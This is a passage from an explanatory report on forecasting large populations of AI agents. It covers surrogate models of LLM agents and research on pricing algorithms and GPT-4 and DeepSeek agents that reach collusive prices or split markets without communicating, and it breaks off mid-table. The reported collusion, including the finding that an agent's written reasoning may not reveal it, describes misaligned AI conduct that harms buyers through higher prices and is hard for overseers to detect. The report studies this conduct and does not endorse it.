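3. Put copies of the fitted household into a reconstruction of EconAgent's market and run it on a laptop with any number of households.

If a household's constant and weighted inputs add up to u, its probability of working is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which is 50% when u is 0 and about 88% when u is 2. Recording 3,000 decisions cost $0.44. One or two thousand decisions were enough to make the surrogates accurate when they had four inputs, but with fewer inputs they stayed inaccurate however many decisions Itkin collected.

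The surrogates are fitted only to individual decisions, so any pattern they produce in the whole economy is a forecast. EconAgent's published correlation for the Phillips curve was −0.619. Itkin's surrogates gave −0.73 when the prompt asked DeepSeek to reason before deciding and −0.43 when it did not. More dramatic wording about inflation changed these figures to −0.66 and +0.04, respectively. Like the naming-game table, a surrogate is valid only for one model and one prompt.

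### When one average agent is enough

The forecasting method that takes the least compute replaces the whole population with a single average agent. Itkin argues that whether this works depends mainly on what each agent sees.

Suppose the store publishes the share of refund claims it has approved today, and an assistant files a claim with probability 64% if it reads 20%, 80% if it reads 50%, and 92% if it reads 80%. The true share is 50%. If all 10,000 assistants read that number, about 8,000 will file, which matches the forecast based on the average assistant. As in the mean-field calculation, the forecast is off only by chance, and the error in the predicted share of assistants that file shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

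Now suppose the store publishes nothing, and each assistant judges from the few claims its contacts have made. Half of the assistants see an approval rate of 20% and half see 80%. The average is still 50%, but the average probability of filing is (64% + 92%)/2 = 78%. The forecast of 8,000 claims is therefore 200 too high, and a forecast for a million assistants would still be two percentage points too high. The error arises because seeing 20% instead of 50% lowers an assistant's probability of filing by 16 points, while seeing 80% raises it by only 12. The two changes would cancel if the probability rose linearly with the approval rate.

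The same reasoning works for any smooth curve. Let A(g) be the probability that an agent acts when it sees the true value g, and suppose that each agent instead sees g + δ, where δ averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. For small errors,

A(g + δ) ≈ A(g) + A′(g)δ + ½A″(g)δ².

Here A′ is the slope of the curve and A″ is its curvature. Averaging over the agents removes the middle term because positive and negative errors cancel. But δ² is never negative, and its average is σ², so a bias remains:

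b = ½A″(g)σ².

Chance adds an error of about s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the agents' responses. A larger population helps until this chance error is as small as the bias, which happens at about

N* = s²/b².

In the example, s is 0.14 and b is −0.02, so N* is 49 assistants. (This counts only the variation in what assistants see. Each assistant's own randomness would raise the number.)

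Itkin calculated N* for the two decisions copied from DeepSeek, how much to consume and whether to work. Consumption responds almost linearly, so larger populations keep reducing the error up to about 25,000 households. The probability of working levels off at high values of the signal, and its N* is only about 29. In simulations of 100 to 3,200 households, the error for work stayed at about 0.018, while the error for consumption kept falling.

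Itkin had predicted that private errors would average out for both decisions, and arrived at the curvature explanation only after the result for work contradicted this. Further tests on 13 sets of decisions from models by five developers support the explanation. The bias ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.018, and where it was larger, adding agents stopped helping at smaller population sizes. The values of N* are rough, since the simulations gave about 140 for the decisions where the formula gives 29. Itkin also ran these tests on fitted copies that received noisy signals from the program, so the tests show when an average agent can stand in for many copies, but not whether the copies behave like live LLM agents.

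### Communities, neighbours and markets

Errors that a whole community shares do not cancel within it. If the 10,000 assistants live in 49 towns and all those in a town read the same local figure, this error is as large as it would be with 49 independent assistants. Adding assistants reduces this error only if it also adds towns. A forecaster can remove most of it by modelling one average assistant per town. This worked in 12 of Itkin's 13 tests. In the other, which used GPT-4o mini, it reduced the error by less than the factor of two Itkin had required.

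When agents respond to particular neighbours, the forecaster also needs to know the network. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 LLM agents, an invitation to a party reached 13 of them by word of mouth. Itkin's surrogates spread it to an average of 11.4 agents when each had about six acquaintances, but to all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. The match at six acquaintances is weak evidence because Itkin did not have Smallville's actual network and the result depended heavily on the number assumed. Four acquaintances gave about seven informed agents, and ten gave about 19.

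Accurate copies of the agents may also fail to predict aggregate outcomes if the simulated market is wrong. Itkin fitted surrogate traders to decisions that language models made in response to prompts modelled on TwinMarket, a simulated stock market. The surrogates followed trends and copied other traders, as expected, but large price moves were no more common than in a normal distribution. Large moves became much more common when Itkin increased how strongly each trade moved the price, a setting that can't be determined by testing the traders.

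Itkin combines these ideas into a general rule that a surrogate's error is at most the sum of three terms, which account for whom each agent responds to, memory and curvature. Itkin proves parts of this for simple cases but calls the general rule a heuristic, since the terms have no general derivation. A forecaster can use the rule to decide what a surrogate must include, but not to guarantee a maximum error.

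### How errors compound

In a rollout, a small error in one step changes the starting point of the next. Suppose that one step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any existing error by at most L. After T steps, the total error e_T is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)), or

e_T ≤ ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is exactly 1, the bound is Tε. For example, a surrogate might have a one-step error of at most 0.01, such as one percentage point in the share of assistants filing claims. Over 20 steps, the bound is 0.57 if L is 1.1 and 0.20 if L is 1. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.10, however long the simulation runs. *SJEPA* (2026) gives a version of the bound that adds L^T times any error in the starting state. With L at 1.1, an initial error of 0.01 could add 0.07 by step 20.

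L depends on the population's current state. If every agent in a majority-following group updated at once, the average opinion m would become tanh(βm). With a majority force β of 1.5, a small error near an even split grows by about half per step, while one near the final majority, at m = 0.86, shrinks by about 60% per step. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to small errors while the outcome is undecided, and a surrogate that is accurate about settled groups may still predict the wrong winner.

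The formula gives the worst-case error, but errors in opposite directions may partly cancel. To measure the actual error, a forecaster has to run the surrogate for as many steps as the forecast covers and compare its results with those of live agents.

### Better about individuals, worse about the group

A surrogate can predict individual assistants more accurately than another and still give a worse forecast for the group. Suppose one surrogate gets 10% of the assistants' decisions wrong, half by predicting claims that don't happen and half by missing claims that do. These errors cancel, so it predicts the total correctly. Another gets only 6% wrong, but always by missing claims, so it undercounts claims by 6% of the number of assistants.

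In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin looked for such reversals in 9,455 recorded runs from El and colleagues' experiment with groups of 32 arguing agents. The 16 settings combined four language models, two types of question, and two tests, one on new questions alone and one on new questions with a new type of network. Adding neighbours' positions to a surrogate improved its predictions of individuals in all 16 settings. It also improved forecasts of the group's average opinion in 14, though only six of those improvements were statistically clear. Adding agents' past opinions improved individual predictions in 15 settings but had no clear overall benefit for the group forecast.

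The table shows the setting Itkin chose to illustrate a reversal, in which Llama 3.1 8B judges six new political statements on new networks. Log loss penalises a surrogate for giving a low probability to what an agent did. The average opinion runs from −1 to 1, and the group error is the average distance between its predicted and actual values.

| What the surrogate uses | Log loss for individuals | Error for the group |
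|---|---|---|
| Agent's own opinions | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Own opinions and the group's average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The above and neighbours' positions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Each addition to the surrogate improved its predictions of an agent's next opinion but worsened its forecasts of the group. Choosing the surrogate with the lowest log loss would have tripled the group error compared with the simplest surrogate.

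Even between two versions of the same surrogate, the one that predicts individual decisions better can predict the aggregate worse. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, trained a small neural network to copy how LLM agents change their opinions. On the statement that humans will build a city on Mars within 50 years, the version that best predicted individual decisions scored 0.843 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. Its estimate of the share of interactions in which an agent changed its mind was off by 7.1 percentage points. A version from later in training scored 0.835, but its estimate was off by only 2.5 points. Guan and colleagues recommend shortlisting versions by individual accuracy, then choosing the one that best matches the aggregate.

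### A finding that did not replicate

Itkin also ran new groups of 16 and 64 agents, using a Gemma model and a Qwen model. In an early experiment on 20 statements, adding the previous two rounds to the surrogates' inputs made group forecasts worse for Gemma and better for Qwen. This seemed to suggest that the two models use the past differently.

Itkin then fixed the surrogates and the analysis before running 192 groups on 24 further statements. Neither effect was clear this time. The earlier contrast may have depended on the choice of statements, so adding history may not reliably help one model and harm the other.

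With Qwen, past opinions did reduce the squared error of the group forecast, by about 12%, when the surrogate could observe the first three rounds before forecasting the next three. Itkin also tested a far simpler two-state model on the same task. It has only two numbers: the probability that an agent that now agrees will agree in the next round, and the same probability for an agent that now disagrees. Itkin estimated both from the three observed rounds and ignored the network. The model's squared error was 0.0135, against 0.144 for a surrogate that used neighbours' positions and had only its constant adjusted to those rounds.

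For Gemma, neither method was reliably better. The Qwen result shows that observing the actual group for three rounds can be more useful than a detailed model fitted to other questions. It doesn't show that networks are irrelevant, because Itkin adjusted only one number in the richer surrogate. If the store can watch the first hour of a sale, it should compare any surrogate with a simple forecast based on that hour.

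### One set of queries for each type of agent

Another way to cut the cost is to keep the language model but share its answers among similar agents. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) calls this method LLM archetypes and adds it to AgentTorch, a program for large simulations. The researchers sorted 8.4 million simulated residents of New York City into types by characteristics such as age and income, and asked GPT-3.5 three times whether a person of each type would work in a given week. If two of the three answers were yes, each resident of that type worked with probability two thirds. Simulating one weekly decision for the whole city took about 400 queries.

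Chopra and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in a simulation of COVID-19 and employment, with at most 300 queries per step. They calibrated each version to past data, then measured its squared error in forecasting what happened next in the real city.

| Agents | Number simulated | Error, unemployment | Error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM queried for each type | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
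| Fixed rules, no LLM | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| LLM queried for each agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The archetypes did best by a wide margin, but their lead over individually queried agents mostly reflects how poorly 300 agents represent a city. No one could afford to query 8.4 million agents individually, so it is unknown whether archetypes would match them. Chopra (2025) reported in *New Paper at AAMAS 2025* that New Zealand was preparing for bird flu by using AgentTorch to simulate its five million citizens.

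Simulating a larger population does not correct an error in an archetype's estimated probabilities. If the true probability of working is 50% and the model is asked three times, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time, and the simulation will then send everyone of that type to work or no one. Chopra and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 more times per type improved the results significantly. The method also needs agents of the same type to have nearly the same prompt. That holds when everyone sees the same infection figures, but assistants with different memories and contacts would need so many types that the method would no longer save computation.

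### Learned copies and faster models

Neural networks can learn richer surrogates when the forecaster knows who interacts with whom. *Learning Individual Behavior in Agent-Based Models with Graph Diffusion Networks* (Cozzi, Pangallo and colleagues, 2025) copied agents from two classical simulations, which run on simple programmed rules without a language model. One was Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents on a grid move when too few of their neighbours share their colour, and the other was an ecosystem of predators and prey.

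Cozzi and colleagues trained the copies on ten steps of each simulation, with 500 alternative outcomes per step, and tested them on the next 25 steps. In the segregation model, the error in the number of contented agents stayed below 20%. In the ecosystem, the copies reproduced two successive population peaks with an error of about 8%. Copies without the interaction network did not form segregated clusters or reproduce the ecosystem's cycles. These are good results over a period longer than the training data. However, the agents' rules were fixed and the copies received every input that mattered, whereas a store would rarely have such complete information about its customers' assistants.

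Decision models, a new class of AI model, return a probability for every option at once instead of writing an answer. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, found that the best decision models were about ten times faster than the fastest LLM they tested, and could be over 100 times cheaper. However, they tested these models as substitutes for people. When the wage gap between two jobs changed, people and the best decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other, while LLMs switched abruptly. A decision model that imitates people well could therefore be a poor copy of an LLM agent.

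### Checking the copies during the run

A forecaster can also query a few live agents in every round and use their answers to correct the surrogate's predictions for the rest. Suppose the surrogate predicts that 62% of 10,000 assistants will file a claim. The forecaster queries 400 of them at random and finds that 57% file, although the surrogate had also predicted 62% for those 400. The forecaster then lowers the forecast from 6,200 claims to 5,700.

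Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, built such checks into a simulation of public opinion during an imagined subway attack. In each of eight rounds, their program queried representative agents, copied their answers to similar agents, and audited a sample of those copies. It also queried the most unusual agents directly, since no representative matched them well. With 10 million agents, this took about 210,000 queries instead of 80 million.

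Zheng and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the final distribution of opinions was from that of a full simulation. With 10,000 agents, the audits reduced the divergence from 0.075 to 0.019 for the same number of queries. At that population size, a surrogate adapted from Guan and colleagues' system had a divergence of 0.166, compared with 0.014 for the audited method, which used more than twice as many queries. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of queries, a surrogate that learned during the simulation had a divergence of 0.017, close to the audited method's 0.011. Much of the benefit may therefore come from continuing to query live agents, whichever method fills in the rest.

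The audits correct the reported total but not the copied agents' individual opinions, so a wrong opinion can still influence its neighbours in the next round. In an eight-round check with 10,000 agents, the divergence peaked at 0.094 and ended at 0.015, so errors did not build up steadily. A store simulating months of sales would need to check over a much longer period.

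## Forecasting prices set by learning algorithms

A surrogate copies an agent's responses at the time of measurement, so it goes out of date if the agent keeps learning. Suppose two stores let programs set the prices of competing televisions. On Monday, the first store's program ignores small discounts at the second. By Friday, the first store has lost enough sales that its program has started matching the discounts, and the second store's program has learned that discounts no longer win customers. Each program's response function has changed because of what the other did, so Monday's measurements predict Friday's prices poorly.

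In the naming game, researchers accounted for changes in an agent's behaviour by testing it with each of its 1,365 possible memories. This is impossible for a pricing program that stores thousands of numerical estimates and revises one after every period. The forecaster instead needs to know each program's learning rule and run the programs against one another.

### What repeated competition allows

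Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers with a standard model of demand. The probability that a customer buys from store 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 accounts for customers who buy nothing. Each product costs its seller one unit of money. If that unit is $100 and there are 1,000 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per period:

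| Prices | Store 1's profit | Store 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $147 | $22,300 | $22,300 |
| Both charge $193 | $33,750 | $33,750 |
| Store 1 charges $166, store 2 charges $193 | $41,150 | $20,100 |

The Nash equilibrium price is $147. The monopoly price, which maximises the stores' combined profit, is $193. If the stores competed only once, they would not both charge $193, because either could gain by cutting to $166. If they compete in every period, a store can respond to the other's cut. For example, both might charge $193 until either charges a different price, and then charge $147 forever. Economists call this a grim-trigger strategy.

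Against that strategy, a store that cuts its price earns an extra $7,400 once and loses $11,450 in every later period. Whether the cut is profitable depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar received next period. The later losses are worth 11,450 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which exceeds $7,400 if δ is above about 0.39. Two stores with a δ above that can keep the price at $193 without communicating.

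The folk theorem generalises this result. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the version Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published in 1986. If the participants are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. Patient stores could therefore charge $147, $193 or many prices in between, and a forecaster cannot use the theorem to predict which price they will reach.

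### Q-learning

In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error what each action is worth in each situation. It keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit from taking action a in situation s. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the action is one of 15 prices and the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 225 such pairs, so the table has 3,375 entries.

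After each period, the program revises the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit the program earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in that situation. The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the new experience. Suppose both stores charged $178, and the program's estimate for charging $170 next is $600,000. It charges $170, earns $34,500 and reaches a situation whose best action has an estimate of $620,000. With δ = 0.95 and α = 0.15, the new estimate is 0.85 × 600,000 + 0.15 × (34,500 + 589,000), or about $603,500.

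Each program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always chose the price with the highest estimate, it might never discover a better one. In Calvano and colleagues' main setting, it picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million. A single program in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best strategy if it explores enough. This isn't guaranteed when a rival is also learning, because the profit from each price then keeps changing.

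### High prices without an agreement

Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose above the competitive level with the index

Δ = (π − π_Nash)/(π_monopoly − π_Nash),

where π is the average profit per firm once the programs have settled. An average profit of $32,000 would give (32,000 − 22,300)/(33,750 − 22,300), or about 0.85.

That is also the average over 1,000 sessions in their main setting. They tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded, and the average Δ stayed between 70% and 90%. They considered two programs to have settled once neither had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. Settling took 850,000 periods on average with mid-range settings, or about eight years if the stores changed prices every five minutes, but profits began to rise much earlier.

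Individual sessions were harder to predict than the average. The standard deviation of Δ across sessions was 11 percentage points. The two programs ended at the same constant price in 28% of sessions, ended at different constant prices in 37%, and cycled repeatedly through a set of prices in the rest. A forecaster who knows the algorithm and the market can therefore simulate the average profit accurately, but cannot predict which prices two particular stores will charge.

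Calvano and colleagues investigated why prices stayed high by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period, then letting both follow their learned strategies. The rival typically responded by cutting its own price from the equivalent of $178 to about $154. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods, and the initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, made only modest gains, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits (Δ was 16% at a discount factor of 0.35). Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude, which to economists means keeping prices high by rewarding firms that cooperate and punishing those that undercut.

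### Retaliation or unfinished learning

Other researchers think that the programs charge high prices because they never learn how profitable undercutting would be. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) summarises several versions of this argument. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the update rule so that short-sighted programs also revised their estimates for prices they had not charged, and prices fell to the competitive level. Abada and Lambin attributed the high prices to too little exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza described "spontaneous coupling", in which the programs' errors become correlated.

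Coupling can occur without memory or threats. If two programs tend to change prices together, each will mostly have tried $147 when the other also charged $147, earning $22,300, and $193 when the other also charged $193, earning $33,750. The higher price therefore looks better. Neither program will have had much chance to learn that charging $166 earns $41,150 when its rival charges $193.

Den Boer and colleagues showed that a price drop followed by a recovery is not enough to settle the matter, since strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano and colleagues' market, stopped the learning, and ran further tests on the resulting tables. They reproduced the original pattern, but three of their results are hard to explain as learned punishment:

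- When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut.
- When they matched each program with a grim-trigger opponent that started at a cooperative price, 77% undercut it within four periods and put up with low prices from then on.
- A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan of price changes raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

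The two teams also interpret one finding in opposite ways. Calvano and colleagues found that 92% of their pairs of algorithms returned to their usual prices from any of the 225 situations, and interpreted this as a robust ability to resume cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in 89% of their pairs, but objected that such a pair will return after any disturbance, whether or not either algorithm has cheated. Tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took almost three times as long.

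The audit is good evidence that the programs' retaliation does not make undercutting unprofitable in general. The retaliation does discourage the simplest price cuts, and how much profit the programs miss depends on their training. In five pairs that trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%. Other learning methods can produce genuine collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that, in some runs, more advanced algorithms quickly learned collusive strategies that were best responses to each other.

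The cause of high prices matters for a forecast because it affects what would bring them down. If prices are high because rivals effectively punish discounts, a store that experiments with discounts will learn to stop. If they are high only because the programs have stopped experimenting, a store that upgrades to a program that experiments more could find a profitable way to undercut its rivals. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting.

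### Testing one program alone

On either account, a program's behaviour depends heavily on which rival it learned with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured this with an index that has the same form as Δ but uses prices instead of profits. The index averaged 0.67 for programs that had learned together and 0.13 when they paired programs from different runs. If both stores charged the average price, Δ would fall from about 86% to 21%. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same drop, from 85% to about 20%, when they re-matched their programs. When they let learning continue, profits recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

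Calvano and colleagues suggested that competition authorities could obtain firms' pricing algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry. The test would have to include the actual rivals. The trained programs had an average price index of only 0.16 against nine simple opponents that followed fixed rules. An authority that tested one program this way would therefore have seen little sign of the prices that program charged with its usual partner.

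### How small changes move the price

Calvano and colleagues repeated their main experiment with one feature changed at a time.

| Market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Two firms, 15 possible prices | 85% |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices | 70% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

The effect of a change can depend on how long the programs learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tried 100 possible prices but stopped every run after two million periods. Their price index was 0.24, equivalent to a Δ of about 37%, roughly half of Calvano and colleagues' figure. With 100 prices, the table has 10,000 situations instead of 225, so the programs had far less experience of each.

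Prices also depend on how the algorithms learn. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. It also describes a simple game in which one type of algorithm that makes no random choices always learned to cooperate, while one that sometimes chose at random never did. The paper also notes that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The timing of price changes adds more uncertainty. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), earlier studies assumed that sellers change prices either all at once or in turn, but real stores need not do either. A forecaster who knows only that two stores use "learning software" could therefore justify predicting almost any price between $147 and $193.

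### German petrol stations

Data from real markets can show whether prices rise when firms adopt such software, without the forecaster having to know the algorithm. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the team, explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the team looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures:

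- the number of price changes per day;
- the speed of response to competitors' price changes;
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil;
- the response to local weather.

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks happened in the summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available.

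Stations that buy pricing software may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their margins. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters often help pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, so a station earning 8 cents a litre would earn about 9.2 cents after adopting.

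The pattern across markets suggests that the software weakened competition. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, as they should have if the software had only helped stations judge demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40%. Once all had adopted it, a station was more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

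This finding matches the simulations in the direction of the change, but it is not a close test of them. Nobody outside the companies knew which algorithms the stations ran, or whether neighbouring stations had bought the same software, which could have coordinated their prices directly. Any other change that a brand made in 2017 could also have affected both its stations' pricing patterns and their margins. The estimates have also changed since a 2020 draft, in which Assad and colleagues put the increases at 9% overall and 28% where all local stations adopted.

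### AI pricing and markups across the economy

Few industries publish prices in as much detail as German petrol stations do. Firms also do not publicly report whether they use AI to set prices, as Kansas City Fed economists note in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026). *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at US job advertisements. It counts a job as AI pricing if the advertisement asks for AI skills, such as machine learning, and contains the word "pricing". The share of pricing jobs that met this definition rose from 0.12% in 2010 to 1.61% in 2021, then fell to 1.34% in early 2024.

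Adams and colleagues compared this share with the growth of publicly listed firms between 2010 and 2023. Each additional percentage point was associated with 0.26% more growth in a firm's markup, the ratio of its sales to the cost of the goods it sold. The 95% confidence interval was about 0.02% to 0.50% with controls for firms' size, productivity and other initial characteristics. Without those controls, the estimate was the same but the interval included zero. The association appeared only among medium-sized firms, where the estimate was about 1.2%.

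Job advertisements are an indirect measure of adoption. They miss firms that buy pricing software from a supplier, as a petrol station probably would, and firms that move existing staff to pricing. Adams and colleagues checked the measure against Uber's public statements and found the two roughly agreed.

Even an accurate measure would not show that AI pricing leads to collusion. Adams and colleagues explain their results with a model of a firm with no competitors that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. The firm's markup rises because it can set prices closer to that amount. The study therefore offers weak evidence that markups rise with AI pricing and no evidence about how competing algorithms affect one another.

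### Learning that never settles

Calvano and colleagues' programs settled because they explored less and less. Once two programs' strategies stop changing, their prices must become constant or repeat in a cycle, because the programs respond to only 225 situations. If programs keep learning, their prices may do neither.

In *Chaos in learning a simple two-player game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer modelled two players learning rock-paper-scissors. Each player gradually shifts towards the moves that have scored well. If one favours rock, the other learns to favour paper, the first then learns to favour scissors, and so on. In a version where ties benefit one player at the other's expense, some starting points led to regular cycles and others to chaos, in which almost identical starting points lead to very different sequences of play.

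In a chaotic system, a small error e₀ in the starting point grows to about e₀·e^(λt) after t rounds, where the positive number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If the error doubles every ten rounds, an initial error of 0.01 in the probability of one move becomes 0.64 after 60 rounds, and the forecast is useless. Extending the forecast by 100 rounds would require an initial error about 1,000 times smaller. Since the standard error of a measured probability falls with the square root of the number of trials, that would take about a million times as many trials.

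*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2013) examined how common this is. It used randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves, and found three types of behaviour. Players who quickly forgot old results settled on a single outcome. Those with long memories could settle on any of many outcomes if their interests were similar, but often played chaotically if one player's gain tended to be the other's loss. Some of the chaotic play was so complex that it was effectively random, with quiet periods broken by bursts of rapid change.

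Neither study simulated prices. Chaos is probably less likely between two stores than in rock-paper-scissors, because both stores gain when prices are high. A forecaster can check for it by running a simulation twice with the same random draws but slightly different starting estimates. If the two price paths soon separate and stay apart, the forecaster can't predict the price on a particular day far ahead. Many such runs may still give a reliable estimate of the average price, or of how often the price falls below $150.

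## Forecasting prices set by language-model agents

A Q-learning program needs hundreds of thousands of price changes before it settles, which is impractical for most stores. A store that uses a large language model can skip this training by describing its business in a prompt and asking for a price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026) that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

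An LLM agent is in one respect easier to forecast than a Q-learning program, because its model stays the same from day to day. Only its input text changes, including its rivals' latest prices and its own notes. A forecaster can therefore test one agent in as many situations as the budget allows, but may still not know what price several such agents will reach together.

### A few words in the prompt

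Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The competitive price in this market was $147 and the monopoly price was $193. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent read its cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The agents did not have the demand formula and could not communicate with each other.

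An agent set prices much better when it could keep its notes. When GPT-4 had no competitor, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with notes, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased the notes after every period.

The main experiment compared two prompts that a shopkeeper might write without thinking about collusion. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different pricing strategies. One added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other suggested "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales.

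Fish and colleagues ran 21 pairs of agents with each prompt. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, prices averaged $169 over the last 50 periods. With the profitability prompt, prices were significantly higher, sometimes above $193, and the sellers' combined profit was close to a monopolist's. Agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would usually sell more, so those with the profitability prompt did not lack this information.

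An agent's prices also depended on its rival's prompt. When the two sellers used different prompts, the agent with the profitability prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but still more than its rival. The rival earned the higher profit.

Theory predicts that less patient agents will charge less. To test this, Fish and colleagues used a third prompt, replacing the instruction about long-run profit with one saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price stayed at about $169. The agents mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often as before, so the new wording may have drawn their attention to the future even as it instructed them to discount it.

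### Testing whether the written reasons matter

The agents often wrote that they were keeping prices up to avoid a price war. But the reasons a language model gives may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested them. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and had it choose a price again.

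Over 3,024 such trials, the new price was on average $3.90 higher than the original. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by $3.80. The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The written plans therefore affect prices, though altering one plan moves the price by less than a tenth of the $46 gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. The effect might build up over many periods, as each set of plans influences the next, but the experiment measured only a single decision.

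Each agent's price also tended to follow its rival's, as it would if agents punished discounts. After a period in which its rival had charged $10 less, an agent's price was about $1 lower with the profitability prompt and about 20 cents lower with the undercutting prompt. As with Q-learning, this pattern does not establish that undercutting was unprofitable.

A forecaster should be cautious about relying on an agent's explanations. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that a reasoning model's written reasoning cannot explain collusive pricing or reliably reveal it. Asking the agent is no more reliable. GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not help a user collude with other sellers.

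### The same prompt on a newer model

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the profitability prompt. The average price was $179, and the average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-4 agents had reached 55% with the prompt that mentioned undercutting. A forecaster who had tested only GPT-4 and knew that the profitability prompt leads to higher profits would have expected GPT-5.2 to exceed 55%.

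LLM sellers can avoid competing by dividing products between them as well as by charging high prices. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents choose how much of each of two goods to produce. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each seller stopped producing the good that its rival could make more cheaply and never resumed. Buyers' total benefit was about 73% of what it would have been under competition.

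### From one seller to five

Keppo and colleagues directly tested forecasting from single agents. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and first checked whether it could solve pricing problems alone. When they supplied the formula for demand, 96% of its monopoly prices and 88% of its one-shot equilibrium prices were within 5% of the correct answer. When they hid the formula and let one agent experiment without competitors, it settled within 1% of the monopoly price.

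These tests show that the agent can find both the competitive and the monopoly price, but they don't show which one it will approach when it meets another seller. Keppo and colleagues ran ten markets for each number of sellers. All the sellers were patient, meaning that their prompt gave a discount factor of 0.95. A market counted as settled once all its prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods. The competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculated that it is $133 with four sellers in the same market. The same formula gives the competitive and monopoly prices for three and five sellers in the table.

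| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price reached | Increase over $147 | Increase over the market's own competitive price | Periods until settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
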